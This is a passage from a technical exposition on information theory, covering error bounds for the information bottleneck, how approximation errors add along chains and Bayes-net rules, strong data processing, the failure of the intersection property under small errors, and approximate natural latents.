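The repair does not make the solutions meaningful. A T that equals Y with a suitable probability and is otherwise blank can also reach any point on the rising segment. In one run with three clusters, the digits 1 and 7 each had their own cluster and the other eight shared the third. Other runs grouped the digits differently. Because the classes were about equally common, any split into groups of eight, one and one scored nearly the same, whether or not the grouped digits were similar.

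The objection also applies approximately when Y is nearly a function of X. If Y departs from determinism by order ε, the solutions for all β lie within order ε log(1/ε) of the corner. If every value of Y is possible for every x, the curve is strictly concave and has no exact corner. The three readings meet this condition, but the curve bends so sharply at the vote that all values of β from 4 to 13 give practically the same encoder. Anyone who wanted a rate of 0.95 bits would have to search a narrow range of β.

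### Error guarantees

Users of the method rarely know the joint distribution of X and Y, and work with a sample instead. Shamir and colleagues bound the resulting error. For an encoder fixed in advance and m observations, the estimate of I(T;Y) is within

(3|T| + 2) log m √(log(4/δ)) / √(2m) + ((|Y| + 1)(|T| + 1) − 4)/m nats

of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ, where |T| and |Y| are the numbers of labels and of values of Y. The number of values of X does not appear, so one can judge an encoder from far fewer observations than it takes to estimate the joint distribution. But the constants are large. With two labels, a binary Y and δ = 0.05, a million observations guarantee an error of at most 0.24 bits, and ten thousand guarantee nothing useful.

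If the same sample is also used to choose the encoder, the bound must hold for all encoders at once. Shamir and colleagues' simplest bound of this kind grows with the square root of |T||X|, where |X| is the number of values of X. A more refined version shrinks as I(X;T) does. Compression therefore tightens the limit on the estimate's error, which is a reason to compress even when storage is not a constraint.

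Recent work addresses errors of approximation. Armstrong's reduction requires an exactly sufficient statistic, and he notes that approximate sufficiency needs its own analysis. Tavakoli and Bose provide one. Suppose that a statistic U of the data loses ε nats about Y, and that all encoders must work from U instead of X. At every rate, the curve falls by at most

τ log(K − 1) + h(τ), with τ = √(ε/2),

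where K is the number of values of Y and τ is at most 1 − 1/K. The proof combines Pinsker's inequality with the continuity bound for entropy, so for small ε the guarantee is of order √ε log(1/ε). If X takes finitely many values, the largest loss over all β, measured as I(X;Y|T) plus the rate divided by β, is at least ε. For the majority vote the upper bound is 0.55 bits, while the largest drop in the curve is only the 0.047 bits that the vote itself loses.

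Hirche and Winter bound the number of labels. Their method groups together all x whose posteriors p(y|x) are within ε of a common distribution in total variation. At most (2/ε)^|Y| groups are needed, however many values X has, and the curve falls by at most

2ε log|Y| + (1 + 2ε)·h(2ε/(1 + 2ε)).

For a binary Y and ε = 0.01, this is 0.16 bits. The general count allows 40,000 groups, but 50 are enough here because the posterior is a single number between 0 and 1.

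Two other papers study sequences of observations. *On the Information Bottleneck for Ergodic Finite-State Markov Chains* (Tabbara, Fahs and Assaad, 2026) uses an encoder designed for a chain's long-run distribution while the chain is still converging to it, and gives conditions under which the error bounds vanish. *Exponential Error Bounds for Information Bottleneck Source Coding Problems* (2025) bounds the probability that a code for a long block of observations keeps its loss below a target.

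### Several bottlenecks

All these guarantees concern one target Y. The method gives no bound on how errors combine when several bottlenecks compress the same data for different targets, and the separate errors may not determine the combined one. Suppose again that A and B are tosses of two fair coins and C records whether they differ. If A is the data and B and C are the targets, both bottlenecks compress A to a constant T with no error. But B and C together determine A, so the two constants lose one bit of information about the pair.

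## When do errors simply add up along a chain of conditions?

Errors are easier to combine when compressions follow one another and serve a single target. Suppose someone computes a summary T₁ from the data X, then T₂ from T₁, and so on up to T_k. A step may use random numbers, but it can use nothing else about θ, the data or the earlier summaries. Then θ→X→T₁→…→T_k is a Markov chain. Write T₀ for X. Since T_i adds nothing about θ to T_{i−1}, the chain rule gives

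I(θ;T_{i−1}) = I(θ;T_i) + I(θ;T_{i−1}|T_i).

The last term is the sufficiency loss of step i, so each loss is a drop in the information about θ. If we add up the drops, the intermediate values cancel. The same identity applied to X and T_k shows that the total drop is I(θ;X|T_k). Therefore

I(θ;X|T_k) = Σ I(θ;T_{i−1}|T_i).

This is an equality, so the total loss is the sum of the losses at each step. Le Cam deficiency satisfies only the triangle inequality, so the sum over the steps is an upper bound on the total deficiency. We can compare the two by reducing the three noisy readings to the number of ones, then to the majority vote, and then sending the vote over a line that flips it 10% of the time.

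| Step | Bits lost | Deficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Readings to number of ones | 0 | 0 |
| Number of ones to vote | 0.047 | 0.0194 |
| Vote to received vote | 0.352 | 0.0944 |
| Sum of the steps | 0.399 | 0.1138 |
| Actual total | 0.399 | 0.0944 |

The deficiencies add up to more than the true total because each step hurts most in a different decision problem. Losing the margin of the vote hurts most when one can decline to guess, and the noisy line hurts most when one must guess θ.

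*A Characterization of Entropy in Terms of Information Loss* (Baez, Fritz and Leinster, 2011) studies the total information that a deterministic function discards, whether or not it concerns θ. The entropy falls from 2.27 bits for the readings to 1.84 for the number of ones and 1 for the vote, and these losses also add. The paper proves that the drop in Shannon entropy is, up to a constant factor, the only loss measure with three properties: it adds over successive stages, it changes continuously, and when a coin toss decides which of two processes to run, it equals the average of their losses, weighted by the probability of each.

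*The information loss of a stochastic map* (2021) proves that no extension of this measure to random stages can both add over stages and remain non-negative. For example, suppose we measure a stage's loss by the entropy of its input given its output, and each of two stages replaces a fair bit with an independent fair bit. Each stage loses 1 bit, but the two together also lose only 1 bit. Measuring the loss of information about θ avoids this problem, because the second stage receives no information about θ and therefore loses none.

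### Convert to probabilities once

Suppose a chain has 100 steps, each of which loses 0.0001 nats, and we want a bound in total variation. Pinsker's inequality converts each loss into at most √0.00005 ≈ 0.0071, and adding these gives 0.71, which is almost useless. If we add the losses first, the total is 0.01 nats, and converting that gives √0.005 ≈ 0.07. With k equal steps, converting before adding makes the bound √k times larger.

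The triangle inequality can give a loose bound, as it does for a hundred independent coins that each land heads with probability 0.5071. Each coin differs from a fair one by 0.0001 nats in divergence and 0.0071 in total variation. For all hundred tosses together, the triangle inequality again gives an upper bound of 0.71 on total variation, but the actual distance is about 0.056. The bias raises the expected number of heads by only 0.71, while the standard deviation of that number is about 5. Divergence reflects this small effect because it grows with the square of a small bias.

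If we know the errors only in total variation, we usually have to add them using the triangle inequality. Converting them back to bits would require a continuity bound, which can loosen the final bound far more than working in bits would tighten it.

### Three rules for conditional independence

The chain rule for conditional mutual information is

I(X;Y,W|Z) = I(X;Y|Z) + I(X;W|Y,Z).

Three standard rules of inference follow from it. Kenig (2023) states them as information inequalities in *Approximate Implication for Probabilistic Graphical Models*. Let X be independent of the pair (Y,W) given Z to within ε bits.

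- Decomposition: X is independent of Y given Z to within ε. The second term on the right is non-negative, so dropping it gives I(X;Y|Z) ≤ ε.
- Weak union: X is independent of W given Y and Z to within ε. This time we drop the first term.
- Contraction runs the other way. If X is independent of Y given Z to within ε₁, and of W given Y and Z to within ε₂, then X is independent of the pair given Z to within ε₁ + ε₂.

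Contraction is the chain rule, so the errors of its two premises add up exactly to the error of its conclusion. If a condition holds with error at most ε, the two conditions derived from it by decomposition and weak union have errors that add up to at most ε. In the example, the third reading shares 0.411 bits with the first two, which is the sum of 0.320 bits shared with the first and 0.091 bits shared with the second once the first is known.

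Weak union allows conditioning only on a variable that was already part of the independence statement. Conditioning on an outside variable can create dependence.

Kenig gives a two-step example. If A is independent of B, and A is independent of C given B, then A is independent of the pair (B,C) by contraction, and therefore of C by decomposition. The error in this conclusion is at most the sum of the errors in the two original conditions. In longer proofs, if a condition is used twice, its error may count twice, so the final constant depends on the proof. Another common rule, the intersection property, has no bound of this kind.

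### Four rules for graphs

Graphs make longer proofs easier to follow because one graph can represent many independences. Wentworth and Lorell use four rules for deriving one graph from others, each with a bound on the new graph's KL slack.

The Frankenstein rule combines graphs. Suppose P satisfies G₁ to within ε₁ and G₂ to within ε₂, and some order of the variables puts parents before children in both graphs. Then we can build a new graph by taking each variable's incoming arrows from either G₁ or G₂, and P satisfies it to within ε₁ + ε₂. To prove this, we write each graph's slack as a sum with one term per variable. With a common order, a variable's term depends only on which parents it has, so every term of the new slack already appears in one of the old ones. The unused terms are non-negative, so leaving them out cannot increase the total.

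*Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* also gives a tighter version that counts only the terms used. In the example of the three readings, each reading has its own graph, in which it has no arrows and the other two are connected. Each of these graphs has a slack of 0.411 bits. Taking each reading's arrows from its own graph gives a graph with no arrows, which represents joint independence of the three readings. The simple rule bounds the error by 3 × 0.411 = 1.23 bits, while the tighter one gives 0 + 0.320 + 0.411 = 0.731 bits, which is the exact slack of the combined graph.

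If Q satisfies a graph exactly and D(P||Q) is at most ε, then P satisfies the same graph to within ε. This result is called factorization transfer, and it holds because P's own factorization over the graph is at least as close to P as Q is.

The bookkeeping rule applies to conclusions that follow from a single graph. If every distribution that satisfies G₁ exactly also satisfies G₂ exactly, the slack of G₂ is at most the slack of G₁. To prove this, let Q be P's factorization over G₁, so that D(P||Q) is the slack of G₁. Since Q satisfies G₁, it also satisfies G₂, and factorization transfer then shows that the slack of G₂ is at most D(P||Q). Therefore, adding an arrow that creates no loop never increases the slack, and neither does merging two variables into one.

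The condition must hold for every distribution. The bookkeeping rules in *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* originally allowed any reordering within a fully connected group of variables, but a later correction marks this as wrong. For example, reversing the last arrow of A→B→C gives A→B←C, which requires A and C to be independent. If all three variables are copies of one fair bit, the first graph has no slack, but the second has 1 bit. The reordering is valid if no arrows enter the group from outside.

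Suppose Y is nearly a function of X, with H(Y|X) ≤ ε, and a graph containing X holds to within ε′. By the dangly bit lemma, we can attach a copy of Y as a child of X, and the new graph holds to within ε + ε′. Attaching Y adds I(Y;Z|X) to the error, where Z is all the other variables in the graph, and this term cannot exceed H(Y|X). If Y is computed from X with fresh random noise, the term is zero, however large H(Y|X) is.

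### A short derivation

Suppose two teams each have three instruments that measure θ, and each team reports only its majority vote. Each vote loses 0.0467 bits of the information about θ in that team's readings. We can use the graph rules to bound how much of the information about θ in all six readings is lost when we keep only the two votes. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be the teams' readings and V₁ and V₂ their votes.

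1. Given θ, the two sets of readings are independent, so the graph Y₁←θ→Y₂ holds exactly. Each vote is a function of its team's readings, so the dangly bit lemma adds the votes at no cost.
2. The graphs θ→V₁→Y₁ and θ→V₂→Y₂ each hold to within 0.0467 bits. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* has a further rule, stitching, for joining two graphs at the variables they share. Its cost is the sum of their slacks plus the error in saying that the shared variables separate the two sides. Here that error is zero, so Y₁←V₁←θ→V₂→Y₂ holds to within 0.0934 bits.
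3. In any distribution that satisfies this graph exactly, θ is independent of all the readings given the two votes. By the bookkeeping rule, I(θ;Y₁,Y₂|V₁,V₂) is at most 0.0934 bits.

Direct algebra gives the exact answer. Because Y₁ and Y₂ are independent given θ,

I(θ;Y₁,Y₂) = I(θ;Y₁) + I(θ;Y₂) − I(Y₁;Y₂),

and the same formula holds for the votes. Subtracting one from the other gives

joint loss = ε₁ + ε₂ − [I(Y₁;Y₂) − I(V₁;V₂)],

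where ε₁ and ε₂ are the separate losses. The bracket is never negative, by data processing, and here it is 0.055 bits. The true loss is therefore 0.039 bits, less than half the bound and even less than one vote loses alone. With six readings, θ is usually so clear that the margins matter less.

Both methods give the constant 1 in front of each loss. No smaller constant works in general, because when θ consists of two unrelated bits and each team measures a different one, the bracket is zero and the joint loss equals ε₁ + ε₂. The graph proof is easier to extend to many teams, but it doesn't show how much the teams' information overlaps.

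### Independences read off a graph

A directed graph usually implies many more independences than the ones that define it. D-separation is the standard test for finding them. To check whether A and B are independent given C, the test considers every path between them, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A variable in C blocks a path through it unless both of the path's arrows at that variable point into it. A variable that both arrows point into blocks the path unless it or one of its descendants is in C. If every path is blocked, C d-separates A from B, and they are independent given C in every distribution that satisfies the graph.

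People who learn graphs from data omit an arrow when the measured dependence is small, so the defining conditions hold only approximately. Kenig (2021), in *Approximate Implication with d-Separation*, proved that the test remains reliable, and the 2023 paper simplifies the proof. If C d-separates A from B, then

I(A;B|C) ≤ Σ I(Xᵢ; Rᵢ | X_pa(i)),

where Rᵢ is again the set of earlier variables that are not parents of Xᵢ. The right side is the graph's KL slack, so an independence read off the graph has at most the total error of the conditions that define it.

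A short proof uses KL divergence. Let Q be P's factorization over the graph, so that D(P||Q) is the slack. Ignoring variables outside A, B and C cannot increase the divergence. Under Q, A and B are exactly independent given C, and the divergence from P to any such distribution is at least I(A;B|C). Kenig instead removes the variables one at a time, starting with the last, and uses only the basic inequalities that all entropies satisfy, so that proof also covers functions that obey these inequalities but are not the entropies of any distribution.

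For example, suppose an assembly line has 20 stations, and the state of a part after each station depends on its earlier history only through its state after the previous station, to within 0.001 bits. Errors can occur only from the third station on, so the 18 errors add up to at most 0.018 bits. Given the state after station 10, the earlier states are therefore independent of the later ones to within 0.018 bits. Only the conditions for the variables in question and their ancestors matter, so the bound for the first 12 stations alone is 0.010 bits.

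If X₁ has no arrows and all the other variables are connected to one another, the defining conditions are that X₁ is independent of each later variable given the ones between them. By the chain rule, the errors in these conditions add up to exactly I(X₁;X₂,…,X_n).

Errors do not simply add up in undirected graphs, where a missing edge between two variables means that they are independent given all the others. If every combination of values has positive probability and these conditions hold exactly, two parts of the graph are independent given any set of variables that separates them. Kenig proves that for every constant λ, there is a distribution, positive everywhere, in which the error of this conclusion is more than λ times the total error of the conditions. Inferring independence from separation relies on the intersection property.

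Kenig gives finite bounds for conclusions that do not need the intersection axiom. If every condition mentions all the variables, or if every condition is an unconditional independence, the error I(A;B|C) is at most the conditions' total error times the number of variables in A or in B, whichever is smaller. With three variables in A and five in B, the factor is 3, compared with 15 in earlier work, which used the product of the two numbers.

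### When noise shrinks earlier errors

Adding errors treats an early mistake as permanent, but a noisy step can erase part of it. Strong data processing inequalities measure this effect. For a channel from X to Y, they give a number η such that

I(U;Y) ≤ η I(U;X)

for every U that affects Y only through X. Ordinary data processing is the case η = 1. The same η also bounds the fraction of any KL divergence between two input distributions that survives the channel.

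The binary symmetric channel, which flips a bit with probability δ, has a simple formula. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, give the contraction factors as

η = (1 − 2δ)² for information and KL divergence,

η = |1 − 2δ| for total variation.

For δ = 0.1, these are 0.64 and 0.8. A single reading carries 0.531 bits about θ. Flipping it again with probability 0.1 leaves 0.320 bits, or 60% of the original, just under the limit of 64%. The inequality also applies for each value of Y, so noise reduces errors in conditional independence too. If X and Z are independent given Y to within 0.01 bits, and X passes through five of these channels, the error falls to at most 0.01 × 0.64⁵, or about 0.001 bits.

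Dobrushin showed that a channel's contraction factor for total variation is the largest total variation distance between its output distributions for any two inputs. The factor for KL divergence is never larger. If two inputs have outputs that never overlap, the factor for total variation is 1. A deterministic summary that isn't constant always has two such inputs, so strong data processing gives no general improvement for chains of deterministic summaries.

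Contraction can keep an accumulating error bounded. Suppose that a simulator of a Markov chain makes a new error of at most ε in total variation at each step, while the true transition shrinks existing errors by a factor η. If e_t is the error in the distribution of the state at time t, the triangle inequality gives

e_{t+1} ≤ η e_t + ε,

so starting from zero, the error never exceeds ε(1 + η + η² + …) = ε/(1 − η). Take a bit that flips with probability 0.1 at each step, and a simulator that flips 0 to 1 with probability 0.11 and 1 to 0 with probability 0.09. Then ε is 0.01 and η is 0.8, so the error is at most 0.05 after any number of steps. The bound is the best possible here. In the long run, the simulated bit equals 1 with probability 0.55 and the real one with probability 0.5. Without contraction, adding the errors would give a useless bound of 1 after 100 steps.

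Polyanskiy and Wu describe a similar use by Boyen and Koller, who wanted to track the hidden state of a large system from noisy observations. There are too many exact probabilities to store, so the tracker approximates them after every observation. Boyen and Koller showed that the accumulated error stays bounded because the system's randomness shrinks earlier errors.

This protection applies to the current state but not to the whole history. In the flipping-bit example, the KL divergence between the real and simulated histories grows by about 0.00056 nats per step without limit. Anyone who sees a long enough record can tell the two apart, even though the latest bit alone gives little evidence.

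Polyanskiy and Wu extend contraction to directed graphs. Suppose we keep each variable except the source independently with probability equal to its contraction factor, and remove it otherwise. The contraction factor from the source to a set of variables is then at most the probability that some directed path between them survives. For a single path, that probability is the product of the factors along it. For the three readings, each with a factor of 0.64, the bound is 1 − 0.36³ = 0.953. Since θ has an entropy of 1 bit, the readings can carry at most 0.953 bits about it, and they carry 0.862.

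The contraction factor can be smaller when the distribution of the input is fixed. *A Sharp Mutual Information Bound for Binary Pairs* (2026) uses the factor for a fixed input distribution to settle a conjecture of Anantharam, Gohari, Kamath and Nair. Among all pairs of binary variables with a given factor, a fair bit and its copy through a binary symmetric channel have the largest mutual information. Any binary pair with a factor of 0.64 therefore shares at most 0.531 bits, the amount that one reading carries about θ. The result also covers repeated measurements. If one person sees n independent fair bits, another sees noisy copies of them, and each computes a single bit from what they see, the two computed bits share no more information than one original bit and its copy.

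## Which exact implications break down under small errors?

Undirected graphs do not control errors because reading independences off them relies on the intersection property. Under this property, X is independent of the pair (Y,Z) if X is independent of Y given Z, X is independent of Z given Y, and every combination of values has positive probability.

The intersection property can fail unless the joint distribution is strictly positive. Suppose X, Y and Z are all copies of one fair bit. Y gives no further information about X once Z is known, and Z gives none once Y is known. Both premises hold exactly, but the conclusion fails because X has one bit of mutual information with the pair (Y, Z). *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (2014) covers continuous variables, for which the property holds if the joint density is strictly positive and can fail if there is no joint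 density.

### Small errors in the premises, a full bit in the conclusion

Let Y be a fair bit, let X = Y, and let Z be Y flipped with probability 0.001. Then I(X;Z|Y) = 0 because Y determines X, and I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) ≈ 0.0114 bits because X = Y. Although both conditional mutual informations are zero or close to it, X shares 1 bit of information with the pair (Y,Z).

Some combinations have probability zero here, because X never differs from Y. If X also differs from Y with probability 0.001, independently of Z, all eight combinations have positive probability and the exact rule applies, but the failure remains. The failure can also occur when each measurement is quite noisy. Let X be the bit θ, and let Y and Z be the readings from two sets of ten instruments, where each instrument errs 10% of the time. Either set of readings nearly determines θ, so the other adds very little information about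 it.

| Example | I(X;Y) given Z, bits | I(X;Z) given Y, bits | I(X;Y,Z), bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = Y, Z wrong 0.1% of the time | 0.0114 | 0 | 1 |
| X also wrong 0.1% of the time | 0.0094 | 0 | 0.989 |
| θ and two teams of ten instruments | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | 0.99999 |

As the error rates in the second row tend to zero, the premise errors also tend to zero, but the shared information tends to 1 bit. So a bound of the form "λ times the total error" fails for every λ, as does any other bound that depends only on the premise errors and tends to zero with them. The positive distributions come arbitrarily close to the copied bit, which satisfies both premises but violates the conclusion.

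### What a lower bound on probabilities buys

In one case the errors simply add. Boege (2025), in *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence*, shows that the intersection property holds whenever I(X;Y) ≤ I(X;Y|Z), that is, whenever learning Z does not reduce the information that X and Y share. The approximate version follows from the chain rule:

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) ≤ I(X;Y|Z) + I(X;Z|Y).

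This condition always holds when Y and Z are independent of each other. Trouble arises when they are strongly dependent, and a lower bound on probabilities limits how strong the dependence can be. Let r be the largest probability of any pair of values (y,z) divided by the smallest. Then

I(X;Y,Z) ≤ r · [I(X;Y|Z) + I(X;Z|Y)].

The proof first replaces the distribution of (Y,Z) with the uniform distribution over all N pairs of values, keeping P(x|y,z) unchanged. This makes Y and Z independent, so the conclusion's error is at most the sum of the premise errors. Each of the three informations is an average, over the pairs, of the KL divergence from P(x|y,z) to a reference distribution, and the reference that defines the information minimizes this average. Moving to uniform weights therefore multiplies each premise error by at most 1/(N·p_min), where p_min is the smallest probability of a pair.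 Moving back to the original weights multiplies the conclusion's error by at most N·p_max, where p_max is the largest. The product of the two factors is r.

The bound weakens as r grows. If Z differs from Y 10% of the time, r is 9, and the guarantee is useful. If Z differs 0.1% of the time, r is 999, and the bound for the second row of the table is 9.4 bits, although X contains only one bit. A better proof could not improve this factor much, because when X is a very faint copy of Y that agrees with it 51% of the time, the conclusion's error is about 250 times the total error of the premises.

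For the two teams of instruments, r is about 1.7 billion. Probabilities usually shrink exponentially as variables are added, even when no single interaction is strong. A lemma in *Efficient Learning of Discrete Graphical Models* (2019) shows that any setting of n binary variables has probability at least (e^(−2γ)/2)ⁿ, where γ limits the strength of the interactions on each variable. With γ = 1 and ten variables, this lower bound is 2 × 10⁻¹². The bound alone can't rule out a factor of several hundred billion. Assuming only that all probabilities are positive, without a specific lower bound, gives no guarantee.

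### What the exact premises do imply

Without positivity, the two premises still have an exact consequence, the double Markov property. If X is independent of Y given Z, and of Z given Y, then there is a variable W such that Y and Z each determine W, and X is independent of (Y,Z) given W. In the copied-bit example, W is the bit.

*Conditional Information Inequalities for Entropic and Almost Entropic Points* (Kaced and Romashchenko, 2012) gives a short proof. For any pair (y,z) that can occur, the premises imply that X has the same distribution given y, given z, and given both. Let W be that distribution. Either y or z alone is enough to determine W. Once W is known, y and z add nothing about X, because W is already the distribution of X given both.

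The converse holds too. *Distributed Hypothesis Testing Against Dependence* (2026) states the property as an equivalence and traces it to an exercise in Csiszár and Körner's textbook.

The property also shows how much positivity is enough for the intersection rule. Take the graph with a vertex for each value of Y and each value of Z, and an edge between y and z if the pair can occur. W is the same at both ends of every edge, so if the graph is connected, W is constant and X is independent of (Y,Z). Boege notes that this criterion concerns only the pair (Y,Z), so X may be any discrete variable. The criterion is sufficient but not necessary. If Y and Z are copies of one bit and X is an unrelated coin flip, the graph has two components, but X is still independent of (Y,Z).

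Whether the drawing is connected depends only on which pairs of Y and Z values are possible, not on how likely they are. If Z is an exact copy of Y, a variable W that both Y and Z determine can carry a full bit, but if Z is wrong once in a million times, the drawing is connected and W must be constant. The most detailed such W, called the Gács–Körner common part of Y and Z, therefore disappears under even the slightest noise of this kind, which matters for whether natural latents exist.

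A weaker requirement is that Y and Z each nearly determine W. In the first example, W = Y meets this requirement, since H(Y|Z) is only 0.0114 bits. The two premises are also the redundancy conditions for a latent X of the observed variables Y and Z, and the failed resampling theorem for natural latents assumes them.

### Which implications survive with a fixed factor?

Kenig and Suciu treat the question in general. Suppose that a list of independence conditions Σ implies another condition τ when all errors are zero. The implication relaxes if there is a finite factor λ such that

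error of τ ≤ λ · (sum of the errors in Σ)

for every distribution. Contraction, for example, relaxes with λ = 1.

| Premises and proof | Conclusion | Factor λ |
|---|---|---|
| Each premise mentions all n variables, or states that some variables determine others | Some variables determine others | 1 |
| The same | Any conditional independence | At most n²/4 |
| Any premises, if Shannon's inequalities alone prove the implication | Any conditional independence | Finite, at most (2ⁿ)! |
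| Any premises, no restriction on the proof | Any conditional independence | Sometimes no finite factor |

The factor n²/4 comes from splitting the conclusion into at most n²/4 independences between single variables, each with an error no larger than the total error of the premises. Kenig later reduced this factor for the case where every premise involves all the variables.

Shannon's inequalities are the statements that conditional entropies and conditional mutual informations are never negative, and whatever follows from adding these statements together. For n variables the basic statements form a finite list, so the region they allow has flat sides. If a linear quantity cannot be positive when the premise errors are zero, it can rise only at a limited rate as the errors grow, and that rate gives λ. For four variables, the general bound on λ is 16!, about 2 × 10¹³. The worst case that Kenig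 and Suciu give needs only a factor of 3, and they leave the true maximum open.

### A counterexample in full

Their example of an implication without a finite factor has four premises:

- C and D are independent given A.
- C and D are independent given B.
- A and B are independent.
- B and C are independent given D.

In the exact case, the double Markov property can be used to prove the conclusion that C and D are independent. Since C ⊥ D given B and B ⊥ C given D, there is a variable W, determined by B and also by D, such that C is independent of (B,D) given W. A is independent of B, which determines W, so A is independent of W. C is independent of D given A, and D also determines W, so C is independent of W given A. By contraction, W is independent of (A,C), and therefore of C. A second contraction shows that C is independent of (B,D), and therefore of D. Boege lists the same implication,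 with different variable names, as a sufficient condition for the intersection property.

Now take this distribution, which Kenig and Suciu adapt from work by Kaced and Romashchenko:

| A | B | C | D | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ − ε |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ − ε |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | ε |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ε |

B is a fair bit whatever the value of A, so A and B are independent. If A = 0 then C is always 0, and if A = 1 then D is always 0. A constant is independent of everything, so C and D are independent given A. Similarly, if B = 0 then D is always 0, and if B = 1 then C is always 0, so C and D are independent given B. Three of the four premises therefore hold exactly.

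Only the independence of B and C given D fails. When D = 1, both are constant. When D = 0, each equals 1 with probability about 2ε, but they never both equal 1. If they were independent, both would equal 1 with probability about 4ε², so the dependence is tiny, with I(B;C|D) about 2.9ε² bits. The dependence between C and D is much larger. C equals 1 with probability ε, and this rules out D = 1, which otherwise has probability about 1/2. Observing C = 1 therefore gives nearly 1 bit about D, so I(C;D) is about ε bits.

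| ε | Total error of the premises, bits | Error of the conclusion, bits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00029 | 0.0098 | 34 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000029 | 0.0010 | 346 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000000029 | 0.00010 | 3,465 |

The ratio grows without limit, so no λ works. But both errors shrink together, which they did not do for the intersection property. An infinite family of inequalities that František Matúš proved in 2007 shows how the conclusion's error is controlled. For every positive whole number k,

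I(C;D) ≤ I(C;D|A) + ((k+3)/2)·I(C;D|B) + I(A;B) + ((k+1)/2)·I(B;C|D) + (1/k)·I(B;D|C).

Kenig and Suciu give the coefficient of I(B;C|D) as (k−1)/2, but with k = 1 that version fails for their own distribution when C and D are swapped. The form above follows from the version in Kaced and Romashchenko.

If the premises hold exactly, only the last term remains, and it vanishes as k grows. If the premises have a total error of e bits, a larger k magnifies that error, so k has to balance it against the last term. When B or D is a single bit, the last term is at most 1/k, and choosing k near √(2/e) gives a bound of about √(2e) + 1.5e. In the example with ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.024 bits and the true error is 0.0098 bits. The square root is the right order of growth, since the conclusion's error in the example is about 0.6√e.

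Kenig and Suciu prove a general theorem of this kind. For every η > 0 there is a λ such that

error of τ ≤ λ · (sum of the errors in Σ) + η · H(all the variables).

The theorem requires the implication to hold for both entropies and their limits. A limit can come from a sequence of distributions on ever larger alphabets, and there may be no single distribution that attains it.

### Inequalities that need exact constraints

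Conclusions can also be inequalities. Kaced and Romashchenko call an inequality essentially conditional if it holds whenever certain information quantities are exactly zero, but adding multiples of those quantities to it never produces an inequality that holds for all distributions. They identify several on four or five variables. The oldest, which Zhang and Yeung proved in 1997, says that if A and B are independent, and also independent given C, then

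I(C;D) ≤ I(C;D|A) + I(C;D|B).

A geometric example shows how badly this can fail. Take a plane whose coordinates are the numbers 0 to q − 1, with arithmetic modulo a large prime q. C is a random non-vertical line, and A and B are two random points on it, which coincide with probability 1/q. D is a random parabola that meets C at exactly A and B, or is tangent to C there if they coincide.

Given the line C, the points A and B are independent. Given either point, the line and the parabola D are independent, so the right side of the inequality is zero. But I(C;D) is 1 − 1/q bits, because a parabola meets only about half of all lines. The only premise that doesn't hold exactly is the independence of A and B, since I(A;B) is (log₂ q)/q bits. For q = 1009, that premise is off by 0.0099 bits, while the inequality fails by 0.999 bits.

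This inequality has no limiting version either. To prove this, Kaced and Romashchenko fix a large q, take many independent copies of the example, and compress the copies of A into a code that is almost independent of the copies of B. Per copy, the premise errors tend to zero and the total entropy stays bounded, but the violation stays close to 1 bit. They show that the inequalities derived from Matúš's family do hold in the limit. They leave one further inequality undecided.

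If an implication holds for every distribution and the variables have fixed finite ranges, the conclusion's error must tend to zero as the premise errors do, because entropies are continuous and the set of distributions is closed and bounded. Convergence may be slow, and may get slower as the ranges grow. The intersection property has no such guarantee, because it assumes that no outcome has probability zero and can fail when one does.

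### A test for a working researcher

To find out whether an exact result will tolerate small errors, go through its proof and check what each step uses.

1. **Only the chain rule and the non-negativity of information.** The result relaxes with a finite factor. Keep every term that the exact proof sets to zero, and the last line gives the factor. For a few variables, a program such as ITIP, which checks Shannon-type inequalities, can verify it.
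2. **Which values can occur together, or that all probabilities are positive.** Treat the approximate version as unproved. Let some probabilities tend to zero and see whether the premises survive while the conclusion fails, as with the copied bit. If so, the theorem needs a numerical lower bound, and the bound belongs in its statement.
3. **A limit of infinitely many inequalities.** Stop at a finite k and choose it to balance the terms. The error will usually grow faster than linearly, as the square root does in the four-variable example.

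A result can still hold approximately under small errors even if one of its proofs depends on which values are possible. For example, Kaced and Romashchenko derive one of their inequalities from the double Markov property. That proof gives no information about small errors, but the inequality also follows from Matúš's family of inequalities, which does give an error bound.

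## What does an approximately natural latent guarantee?

Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different latents. In their September 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell asked when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's without knowing which latent Bob uses. The main theorem about natural latents answers this question. Its proof uses only the chain rule and the non-negativity of information, so it still works when there are small errors.

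The question matters because, as the philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued, models with very different internal structures can make identical predictions. Bob might be a person from another culture, an AI system, or a physicist with a newer theory. In each case, Alice wants her concepts to have counterparts in Bob's model.

### Two versions of the definition

Let X₁ and X₂ be the observables, and let Λ be a latent. Its mediation error is

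I(X₁;X₂|Λ),

the information that the observables still share once Λ is known. Redundancy comes in two forms. The stochastic redundancy errors are

I(Λ;X₂|X₁) and I(Λ;X₁|X₂).

If they are small, someone who has seen one observable can learn little more about Λ from the other. The deterministic redundancy errors are

H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂).

Approximate natural latents, whether stochastic or deterministic, have a small mediation error. A stochastic one also has small stochastic redundancy errors, while a deterministic one has small deterministic redundancy errors, which means that either observable nearly fixes the value of Λ.

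The two forms differ by a single term:

H(Λ|X₁) = I(Λ;X₂|X₁) + H(Λ|X₁,X₂).

The last term is the randomness in Λ that remains after both observations. So every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, with errors that are no larger.

In this example, a coin has an unknown bias with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times to produce batch X₁, then another 1,000 times to produce batch X₂. The median of a batch is its more common outcome, with a tie counted as heads. The table gives the errors of four possible latents in bits, listing the redundancy error given X₁ before the one given X₂.

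| Latent | Mediation error | Stochastic redundancy errors | Deterministic redundancy errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 3.9 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Median of the first batch | 2.9 | 0 and 0.058 | 0 and 0.058 |
| Bias of the coin | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Infinite |
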